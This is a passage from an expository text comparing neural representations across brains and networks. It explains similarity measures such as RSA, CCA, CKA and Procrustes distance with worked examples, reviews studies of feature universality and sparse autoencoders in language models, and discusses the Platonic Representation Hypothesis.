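*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared how two monkeys and four people responded to the same 92 pictures of faces, bodies and other objects. Electrodes recorded 674 single cells in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. In the people, a scanner measured blood oxygen in 316 small blocks of the same region. Within each species, the difference between two pictures was 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the response patterns they produced across the cells or blocks. The difference is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. Across all 4,186 pairs of pictures, the monkey and human differences correlated at 0.49.

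Some of this agreement came from broad categories, since both species separated animate from inanimate things, and faces from bodies. Townsend's small face networks could get high scores from this kind of agreement alone, so the correlations within categories matter more. These were 0.51 among animate things and 0.20 among inanimate ones. Among human faces the correlation was −0.05, which is no evidence of agreement, though 12 faces give only 66 pairs. The two species therefore seem to agree on more than the broad categories, but perhaps not on which human faces look alike.

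The 0.49 compares with a correlation of 0.38 within one species, between the human inferior temporal cortex and the human early visual cortex, which showed almost no division into categories. Two regions can therefore reach a moderate score even when one lacks the main distinction the other makes.

The choice of 1 − r affects what counts as a difference. Halving every activation in the pattern (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) gives (0.45, 0.1, 0.2). The two patterns are 0.50 apart by Pythagoras's theorem but 0 apart by 1 − r. If the weaker pattern were a network's response to a fainter red, RSA with 1 − r would treat the two reds as the same. When a change does not affect a score, mathematicians call it an invariance of that score.

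### One stretched colour space, measured five ways

Suppose a layer with two units places red at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), blue at (0, 1) and yellow at (0, −1), measured from each unit's average activation. In a second network, the first unit's activations are three times as large, so red is at (3, 0) and green at (−3, 0). If that unit's outgoing weights are also one third as large, the two networks give the same output for every input.

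But the distances have changed. In the first network, blue is 1.41 from red and green and 2 from yellow. In the second, blue is still 2 from yellow but 3.16 from red and green, so yellow has gone from blue's farthest neighbour to its nearest. The distance correlation between the two networks is only 0.32.

In canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a program searches for a weighted sum of one layer's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own layer, and continues until it has one pair for each unit in the smaller layer. If that layer has p units and the correlations are ρ₁ to ρₚ, the usual score is their average:

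CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

The program can use any weights, so no invertible linear change, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and skewing, affects the score. The stretched colour space therefore still scores 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks rate the similarity of every pair of inputs. A kernel is a function that gives such a rating, and linear CKA uses the dot product, which one gets by multiplying two patterns unit by unit and adding up the results. "Centred" means that one first subtracts each unit's average activation. If kᵢⱼ is the dot product of inputs i and j in one network and lᵢⱼ is their dot product in the other, then

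CKA = Σkᵢⱼlᵢⱼ / √[Σkᵢⱼ² × Σlᵢⱼ²]

In the first colour network, red has a dot product of 1 with itself, −1 with green and 0 with blue. The stretch turns the 1 and −1 into 9 and −9, but leaves the values for blue and yellow at 1 and −1. Linear CKA between the original and stretched networks is therefore 40 / √(8 × 328), or about 0.78. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a network doesn't change its linear CKA with another network, but stretching a single axis can.

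Procrustes distance measures how far apart the points remain after one has rotated or reflected one network's points to fit the other's as closely as possible:

d = min √[Σ|Qxᵢ − yᵢ|²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two networks' centred points for input i, and the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. No rotation improves the fit between the two colour spaces, so the two points for red remain 2 apart, as do the two for green, and the distance is √8, or 2.83. If we first scale each set of points so that its squared coordinates add up to 1, the distance is 0.46, where 0 is a perfect fit and 1.41 is the worst possible. When the layers differ in width, we must first bring them to the same number of dimensions, and Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the definition doesn't specify how many to keep.

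Neighbour overlap, or mKNN, uses only each input's k nearest neighbours. If Nₖ(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in one network and N′ₖ(i) is the set in the other, then for n inputs

mKNN = (1/n) × Σ|Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

where the bars count the neighbours that both sets contain. With k = 2, red and green keep both of their neighbours after the stretch, while blue and yellow each keep one. The overlap is 0.75, although pairing the four colours at random would already give 0.67 on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, class this as a local measure, since distances to everything outside the neighbourhood have no effect on it.

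| Measure | Changes that it ignores | Score after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size | 0.32 |
| CCA | Shifts and all invertible linear changes | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance, sizes equalised | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall size | 0.46 (0 is a perfect fit) |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbours | 0.75 |

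Three of the measures ignore the same changes but give different scores because they combine the remaining differences in different ways. CKA and the distance correlation are closely related, although the gap between their scores looks large here. According to The Transmitter, RSA and CKA become formally equivalent when RSA also subtracts the mean.

A low score can also be misleading. Suppose two networks, each with one hidden unit, receive a dark, a medium and a light grey surface. The first unit responds with −1, 0 and 1, and the second with 1, −2 and 1. The second response is 3x² − 2, where x is the first, so the first response determines the second. But the products of the paired responses sum to −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so linear CKA and CCA are both 0. The distance correlation is −1, because dark and light are the farthest pair for the first unit and identical for the second.

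Here the zero rules out a linear relation but not a nonlinear one. Still, the second unit has lost information, since it responds to dark and light surfaces alike. One might say that the first unit represents how light a surface is, and the second only whether it differs from medium grey.

### Ten networks and their corresponding layers

Before 2019, machine learning researchers often used CCA and its variants to compare networks. They justified ignoring any invertible linear change mainly by arguing that the next layer can compensate for it, as in the stretched colour network. With these measures, they found little similarity between the middle layers of networks that started from different random weights.

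Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault and devised a test in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to sort the images into ten categories. Only the random starting weights differed. Leaving out the output layer, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network for each layer of one network, and counted how often that layer was in the same position. Guessing would be right about one time in ten.

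| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the correction for size | 22.2% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% or 15.1% |
| CCA | 1.4% or 10.6% |

Linear regression predicts each unit in one layer from a weighted sum of the units in the other. SVCCA drops the directions along which activations vary least, then applies CCA. Averaging the correlations gives the lower figures for CCA and SVCCA, and averaging their squares gives the higher ones.

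CCA is unaffected by invertible linear changes to a layer's activations, which is a mathematical reason to distrust it in very wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property can't distinguish two layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, provided that no input's activation pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Under these conditions, some invertible linear change maps one layer's points exactly onto the other's, so the measure treats the layers as identical.

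Stretching, skewing and shifting can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA always gives two-unit layers a score of 1 on three inputs, unless the three points lie on a line. The score is 1 even when the triangles' corresponding sides are 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, which have a correlation of −1. With four inputs, two units no longer guarantee a score of 1, because no such change can turn the corners of a square into the corners of a triangle and a point inside it.

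Some image networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set. For these layers, CCA would give a perfect score even when comparing a trained layer with random numbers. CCA did better on a set of language-translation networks whose layers all had the same width. On those networks, every measure tested found the corresponding layers more often than chance.

Kornblith and colleagues also objected to the argument that the next layer can undo a linear change. In the simplest networks, training proceeds fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a representation affects what the network learns, even if a later layer could compensate. They also found that the activations of networks with different starting weights vary most along similar directions. CCA gives these directions no more weight than those along which the activations hardly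 vary, while CKA weights each direction by the variation along it.

The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most alike, which is plausible but is something a similarity measure might help us find out. The success rate of 99.3 per cent is how often the corresponding layer scored higher than the others, not how alike the layers were. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 units, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. As with Townsend's small face networks, much of what they shared may have been the division into categories that their training required.

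CKA also has weaknesses. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a 2023 study in which Davari and colleagues made CKA take arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computed.

### Networks that learned to look for one pixel

A high score can also come from the choice of stimuli. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the distances between its states for the ten categories. They then added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, at a position set by its category, and chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the pattern of distances in the first network. If the first network placed cats near dogs, for instance, the cat pixel would be near the dog pixel.

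A second network, trained on the altered photographs, classified them perfectly but did little better than chance when the pixel was missing. It had learned to use the pixel and ignore the animals and vehicles. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the team placed the pixels in positions unrelated to the first network's distances.

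The team got a similar result with brain data from monkeys. They added small patches to pictures the monkeys had seen in an earlier experiment and arranged the patches to match the distances between representations in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied on the patches then matched the brain data as well as a network trained on the objects did.

In these experiments the team first measured the target distances, then built the confound to fit them. Natural photographs would rarely contain a confound that fits so closely, so for the last experiment the team arranged the pixels by general category, with those for animate things near one another and those for faces closer still. This was enough to match the human brain data as well as an ordinary network did. Many properties of photographs could follow such a hierarchy, since dogs and cats resemble each other in shape,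 colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane. Dujmović and colleagues showed that a confound could easily explain a published result, though they did not show that any particular confound does.

In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) likewise argues that RSA can't establish that an image network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain.

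The pixel network is a better example for Fodor and Lepore than the colour networks that received only catalogue numbers, because it receives the same photographs as the network it is compared with. On a causal theory, the pixel network represents the position of a pixel and the other network represents objects. Churchland could answer that their geometries match only for the altered photographs. Their RSA score was low on ordinary photographs, so comparing all their possible states would reveal the difference. This reply is fair, but it means that no score from a limited set of stimuli can establish that two networks share a content, even on Churchland's own theory.

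The opposite error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Suppose the stimuli are north, east, south and west. If these are also the preferred directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and all four responses are equally far apart. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons, and the response to north is closer to the response to east than to the response to south.

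A weighted sum of the neurons can recover the direction perfectly in both arrangements, so they carry the same information. But they are not rotations of each other in activation space, and their linear CKA for the four stimuli is only 0.82. Whether the difference matters depends on the task. An animal that has to treat north specially might do better with one arrangement, while an animal that treats all directions alike has no reason to prefer either.

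### Choosing what to ignore

Recent work has not settled on a best measure. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter measures separated families of models better, and recommends choosing a measure for the distinctions one needs rather than for its popularity. But the test relied on the assumption that models from one family should be more alike, much as the layer test relied on the assumption that layers in the same position should be. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) treats similarity as having several dimensions and combines measures that capture different dimensions. The Transmitter also recommends reporting several measures, and warns against confusing prediction with shared geometry. One network's states may predict another's but not the reverse, as with the two units that responded to greys.

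The Transmitter prefers measures that are true distances, such as Procrustes distance. A true distance limits how quickly small differences between people's concepts can add up. If Joan's concept is 0.1 from John's and John's is 0.1 from Mary's, Joan's can't be more than 0.2 from Mary's.

According to Khaous and Wisniewski, the choice of measure matters less than the choice of what to compare. They tested 27 ways of representing speech in 15 languages against the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Models trained on speech or other audio matched this arrangement better than simple sound measurements did, by 0.0545 on average. Comparing different vowels, but the same number of them, changed that gap by 0.146, while changing the number of vowels made almost no difference. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic and colleagues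 (2024) draw a related lesson from the pixel experiments and favour studies that deliberately alter images to test a theory. For example, an experimenter could change an object's texture but keep its shape, and see which networks' states change.

Even with perfect stimuli, researchers have to decide which changes a similarity measure should ignore. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rising score doesn't mean two geometries are becoming more alike in every respect, so researchers need to say which relations their measure preserves. If the score is supposed to measure shared content, researchers who ignore a change are claiming that it makes no difference to what the network represents.

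A measure that ignores no differences is too strict, since it would count two networks as different in content just because their units are in a different order. Mutual information is too permissive because it ignores every invertible change, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues reject it because it gives the same value for any two layers of a fully invertible network. In such a network, the raw pixels of a photograph would count as having the same content as the layer that sorts it into a category.

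Experts disagree about the measures between these extremes. Kornblith and colleagues want a measure that is sensitive to stretching, because the scale of a direction affects training and is similar across networks. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers measures that ignore linear changes the most natural choice from the standpoint of identifiability, which concerns how far a model's behaviour determines its internal states.

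Churchland's later theory makes content depend on distances, so it seems to require a measure that is sensitive to stretching. Blue was near red and green before the stretch and near yellow after it. He would then have to explain why blue means something different in the second network, even though the next layer cancels the stretch and every output stays the same. A theorist who prefers CCA avoids that problem but has to give up Churchland's explanation of why orange looks more like red than blue does, because CCA ignores how far apart the colours are.

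## Matching single features across language models

CCA and the distance correlation compare whole arrangements of states and give no special role to the axes. That suited Churchland's later theory, which doesn't rely on axes. But separately trained networks might develop matching axes. If each had one axis that responds to French text and another that responds to the names of months, their spaces would share some dimensions, as Fodor and Lepore had demanded.

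A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction in activation space responds to. Feature universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three speculative claims, as Gurnee and colleagues report. The other two were that features are the basic units of analysis and that weights connect them into circuits. If universality held, researchers might one day compile a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model.

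### Units that recur in separate networks

*Convergent Learning* compared four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and performed almost equally well. It matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so the networks shared some features but not others.

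When the team allowed each unit only one partner, some matches became much worse. They suggested that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth without a partner. They also found groups of units that spanned the same few dimensions in different networks, although the individual units within a group pointed in different directions.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the much smaller overlap between copies of GPT-2 using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. For each unit in one copy, they found the best-correlated unit in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the axes of the other copies' layers, and subtracted the new correlations from the original ones. The second search shows how well a unit can be matched by arbitrary directions, so the difference shows how much the units themselves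 contribute. This difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1.3 per cent of the units in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.2 per cent in the small one.

The units that recurred were often easy to interpret. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a unit that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to words beginning with it. Other units responded to places in Canada or Japan, or to any token that followed a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that over 80 per cent of such units stayed universal at later stages of training, and that switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

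The share is low partly because single units are often a poor guide to features. Many units respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A layer with 768 units may have to represent far more than 768 properties. It can do so if each property has its own direction, made up of many units, and only a few properties are present at a time. Two models could then have the same features but hardly any matching units.

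### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. Like Cottrell's compression network, it learns to reproduce its input, which in this case is the activation of one layer of a language model. But its hidden layer is much wider than the input, and the training keeps nearly all of the hidden units at zero for any given token. If h is the model's activation, the autoencoder approximates it as

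h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here d₁ to dₘ are directions in the model's activation space, which together form a dictionary, z₁ to zₘ are the amounts of each, and b is a constant. When a model reads the French word "juillet", its activation might be three times a direction for French text plus two times a direction for months (invented figures). The encoder calculates the amounts from the activation:

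zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Training adjusts the encoder's weights eᵢ, the constants and the directions to bring the approximation as close to h as possible. The widely used TopK version keeps the k largest amounts for each token and sets the rest to zero. Older versions add a penalty for large amounts instead. To interpret an entry in the dictionary, researchers look at the passages that activate it most and often ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

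Even a perfect match between two models' dictionaries would only partly help Churchland, because universal features would fit Fodor's atomism at least as well as Churchland's own view. Researchers identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, so its content again comes from a causal relation. And a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries comes close to Fodor and Lepore's extreme case, in which each concept has its own dimension.

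### Pairing the entries of two dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features also have the same arrangement in different models. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active each dictionary entry is at each token.
2. For each entry in one dictionary, find the entry in the other whose activations correlate with it best.
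3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activate each entry most. Also discard pairs in which several entries have the same partner.
4. Compare the arrangement of the remaining directions in the two models, using SVCCA and RSA.

The last step uses distances between the features' own directions, whereas earlier experiments measured distances between responses to inputs. The method requires two models that divide text into the same tokens, so most of the comparisons were between closely related models.

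The highest scores came from the middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two Google models of different sizes, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the same entries at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. Groups of related features also matched. For 24 emotion features in two small Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. But for 21 country features in two Gemma models, it was 0.39 against 0.17, and this result was not statistically significant.

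Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, studied the same two Gemma-2 models in more detail and got similar results, with a peak of 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA. When they combined groups of features, nature and people scored 0.63, while countries and people scored only 0.03. They attributed the low score to the models being unlikely to group countries and people together during training. However, they compared layer 10 with layer 10 for nature and people, and layer 10 with layer 19 for countries and people, so the choice of layers could also explain the difference.

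Random pairing is a low standard of comparison for these scores, and the filtering had usually removed about 80 per cent of the pairs. Features that respond to the same words in both models do have related arrangements, but this result does not extend to the unmatched features. The gap between the two measures also matters, because only RSA compares the distances on which Churchland's later theory relies. RSA agreement was only about 0.2, even among pairs that the researchers had selected for responding to the same words.

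Some arrangements of features seem to recur across models. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the features for months formed a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B, much as hues did in Townsend's networks. Many texts reflect the natural order of the months, so the data may account for much of the agreement between models, as with colours.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

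A matching experiment assumes that each dictionary lists the features its model actually has. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

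Paulo and Belrose compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, first for the encoder's directions and then for the dictionary's. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of entries met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30 per cent.

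Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unmatched entries were intelligible. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

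In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual dictionary entries recur. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted an entry as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 52 per cent of entries were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent.

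Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable entries referred more often to superficial properties of text. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of those for stable entries.

But together, the unstable entries occupied much the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. For example, suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and the directions in each add up to (1, 1, 1). Yet no direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of the three would count as shared.

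Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this mechanism can produce unstable entries. They generated artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but entries for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove all unstable entries in real models arise in the same way. The result fits the older finding that image networks shared groups of dimensions but not the individual directions within them.

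When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable entries fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The design of the autoencoder made a bigger difference. An older version with a penalty produced only 0.3 per cent unstable entries, but it accounted for less of the variation in the model's activations (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at about the same number of active entries).

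In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a design related to TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of entries that met a strict matching criterion rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. With the least data, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the same features.

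Those percentages may even be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the matching entries have the same number in both dictionaries, 2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other. With so many entries, that would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders started from the same random weights.

### Do the models differ, or does the tool?

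When a feature in one model has no match in another, the second model may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have missed it or split it differently. Lan and colleagues' additional experiments show how much the autoencoder matters. When they trained two autoencoders on Pythia-70M with different seeds, the dictionaries for the same layer had an average SVCCA of only 0.376, whereas the two Gemma-2 models had reached 0.70. In a one-layer model, two dictionaries that differed only in their seeds scored 0.94.

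Pythia-70M scored lower when compared with itself than one Gemma model did when compared with another. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their autoencoders, which they had trained on 100 million tokens, whereas the ready-made ones in their main Pythia experiments had seen about 8 billion. The share of pairs that survived filtering also depended on the autoencoders, and was usually 20 to 30 per cent with the ready-made ones and 2 to 4 per cent with their own.

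A fair test uses the same tool to compare separate models and separate seeds. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for four models with about one billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The study paired each entry in one model's dictionary with the best-correlated entry in another's. The median correlation was 0.45 across models and 0.77 between two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds.

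Seed dependence alone would make the two figures about equal, so the gap suggests that the models themselves, or the ways their activations divide into features, also differ. The size of the gap is uncertain because the figure of 0.77 comes from only one pair of seeds and one model.

Controls with random weights help address the opposite worry, that the features come only from the text and not from what the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any entries were stable across seeds, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70M with a randomised version and found very low similarity, with only about 1 per cent of pairs left after filtering. Few pairs were left even between trained models, so the similarity scores are better evidence than the share of pairs left.

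### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models at once, instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues did this for vision models in 2025 with universal sparse autoencoders. At each training step, the autoencoder encodes one randomly chosen model's activations on a batch of inputs, then tries to reconstruct the activations of all the models from that code.

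SharedSAE adapts the idea to language models that divide text into different tokens. A program first finds stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in every model's tokens. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but entry number 500, for example, is supposed to stand for the same feature in all of them. The four models choose the active entries together. If aₘᵢ is the amount that model m's encoder assigns to entry i, and |aₘ| is the overall size of that model's list of amounts, the entry's score is

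sᵢ = a₁ᵢ/|a₁| + a₂ᵢ/|a₂| + a₃ᵢ/|a₃| + a₄ᵢ/|a₄|

The 128 entries with the highest scores become active in all four models. Dividing by the overall size keeps one model from dominating the choice. In an early version without this step, Gemma had 93 per cent of the influence because its activations were so large. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the entries. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct each model's activations from every other model's amounts.

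The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variation as separate dictionaries did. When each model selected its own 128 entries for the same piece of text, an average of 59 entries appeared in all four selections. Ognev and colleagues put the number expected by chance at about three. The median correlation between models for the same entry was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 for two seeds of one model.

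The training rewarded the agreement that these scores measure, so the scores don't show that the models already had the same features and that separate autoencoders missed many of the matches. Ognev and colleagues tested part of this objection in an earlier version of their set-up by dropping the requirement to reconstruct one model from another's amounts, and the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The remaining correlation doesn't show that the features matched beforehand either, because training still selected the models' entries jointly in half of the steps.

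But joint training doesn't guarantee agreement. When Ognev and colleagues reimplemented universal sparse autoencoders for the same four language models, the median correlation across entries was zero, although some frequently used entries did agree. The method therefore greatly affects how much sharing researchers find.

Models added later provide better evidence. Ognev and colleagues froze the shared dictionary's entries and trained only a new encoder and new directions for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company that had not been used to choose the features. The resulting dictionary reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as one made for it alone, so the features learned from four models were sufficient for a fifth. The new encoder still had to learn when each entry should be active, partly by imitating the choices of the original four.

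An encoder can also combine directions that a model represents separately. Suppose one model has a direction for French text, while another has one direction for French legal documents and a second for all other French. The second model's encoder could respond to either direction, and the shared dictionary would then contain an entry for French that works in both models. The second model already had this feature if any direction that responds to French counts as one, but if the model must also use the direction in its own processing, the match doesn't show whether it did.

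Some evidence suggests that the models use shared entries differently. Scores for how well a description fits the text that activates an entry correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for whether the entry has the described effect on a model's output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial agreement in function. A theorist who thinks content depends on what activates a state could accept many of these entries as shared contents, while one who thinks it also depends on what the state does would accept fewer.

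To find out what the models shared before the joint training, one could train many separate dictionaries for each model, with different seeds, and keep only the entries that recur in nearly every run. If an entry in the shared dictionary had a counterpart among these stable entries in every model, the joint training could not have created the match. One could also include a network with random weights in the comparison. This network would still pass on some information about the words it receives, so a shared dictionary might find common entries in it too. Only agreement above that level would be evidence that the trained models had learned the same features.

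## The claim that vision and language models converge on one representation

The language models that Ognev and colleagues compared had all learned from text, so the features they shared might only reflect how people write. Comparing a language model with one that has only seen pictures is a harder test because, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, two models trained on the same data might become alike by learning its quirks. If models trained on different kinds of data agree, they are more likely to have learned something about the world the data describe.

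Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different models' representations agree and that this agreement is increasing. They claim that neural networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of how probable events in the world are, both individually and together. The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. The models are like the prisoners, and pictures and texts are like the shadows.

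In 2021, Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario" in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues adds that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the world. Networks could also resemble one another because they make the same mistakes or because engineers build them alike, so resemblance alone doesn't establish that their representations reflect those statistics.

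### Pictures and their captions

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They used five vision models and 11 language models, according to Quanta Magazine. For each picture, the team found the ten nearest other pictures in a vision model's activation space, and for its caption, the ten nearest other captions in a language model's space. They then calculated the neighbour overlap between the two models. The overlap is high if, for example, a vision model places a picture of a lighthouse near certain harbour pictures and a language model places its caption near those pictures' captions. The team didn't know which layers would correspond, so they compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

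Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. But the scores only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the models shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. Pairing pictures and captions at random would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, although choosing the best of many pairs raises the score expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

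Later results suggest that the captions were part of the problem. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) used the same numbers of pairs and neighbours but also tried cleaner and more detailed captions. With these, vision and language models scored above 0.3. Two vision models or two language models scored about 0.5, which is a more realistic standard than 1. So vision and language models share a good deal, but clearly less than two models of the same kind do.

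Herbst and colleagues also tested whether neighbour overlap with vision models rises with capability in 21 newer language models. The correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on a maths test, although Huh and colleagues had found that models closer to vision models also did better on that test. Agreement with vision models may depend more on knowledge of the world than on general ability.

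Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 visual tasks were more alike. The choice of models makes this result harder to interpret, because 56 of them were trained on image collections that were partly or wholly synthetic. Networks trained on different artificial patterns might well perform worse and differ more from one another, so the training data may explain some of the trend.

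### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why networks should converge. The first is that each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs might get by with the shape of the ears, but ear shape won't help it judge distances or recognise furniture. Networks that learn many tasks therefore have fewer ways to differ.

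The second reason is that large networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, while small networks may reach different approximations of it. The third is that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity to represent the same data in different, complicated ways.

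The third reason is important because the first two mainly concern what a network can do, and Theiss and colleagues showed that networks can compute the same function with very different internal geometries. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar point about a simplified type of network that can be analysed mathematically. These networks can converge perfectly, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't have matching representations. For these networks to converge, training must therefore favour the matching solutions over others that perform equally well.

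Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, object that all three reasons explain why networks might share more and more structure, but not why they share any in the first place. To explain that, Huh and colleagues need to say what the networks are converging on.

### Co-occurrence in an ideal world

Their account concerns contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. The relevant quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

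PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

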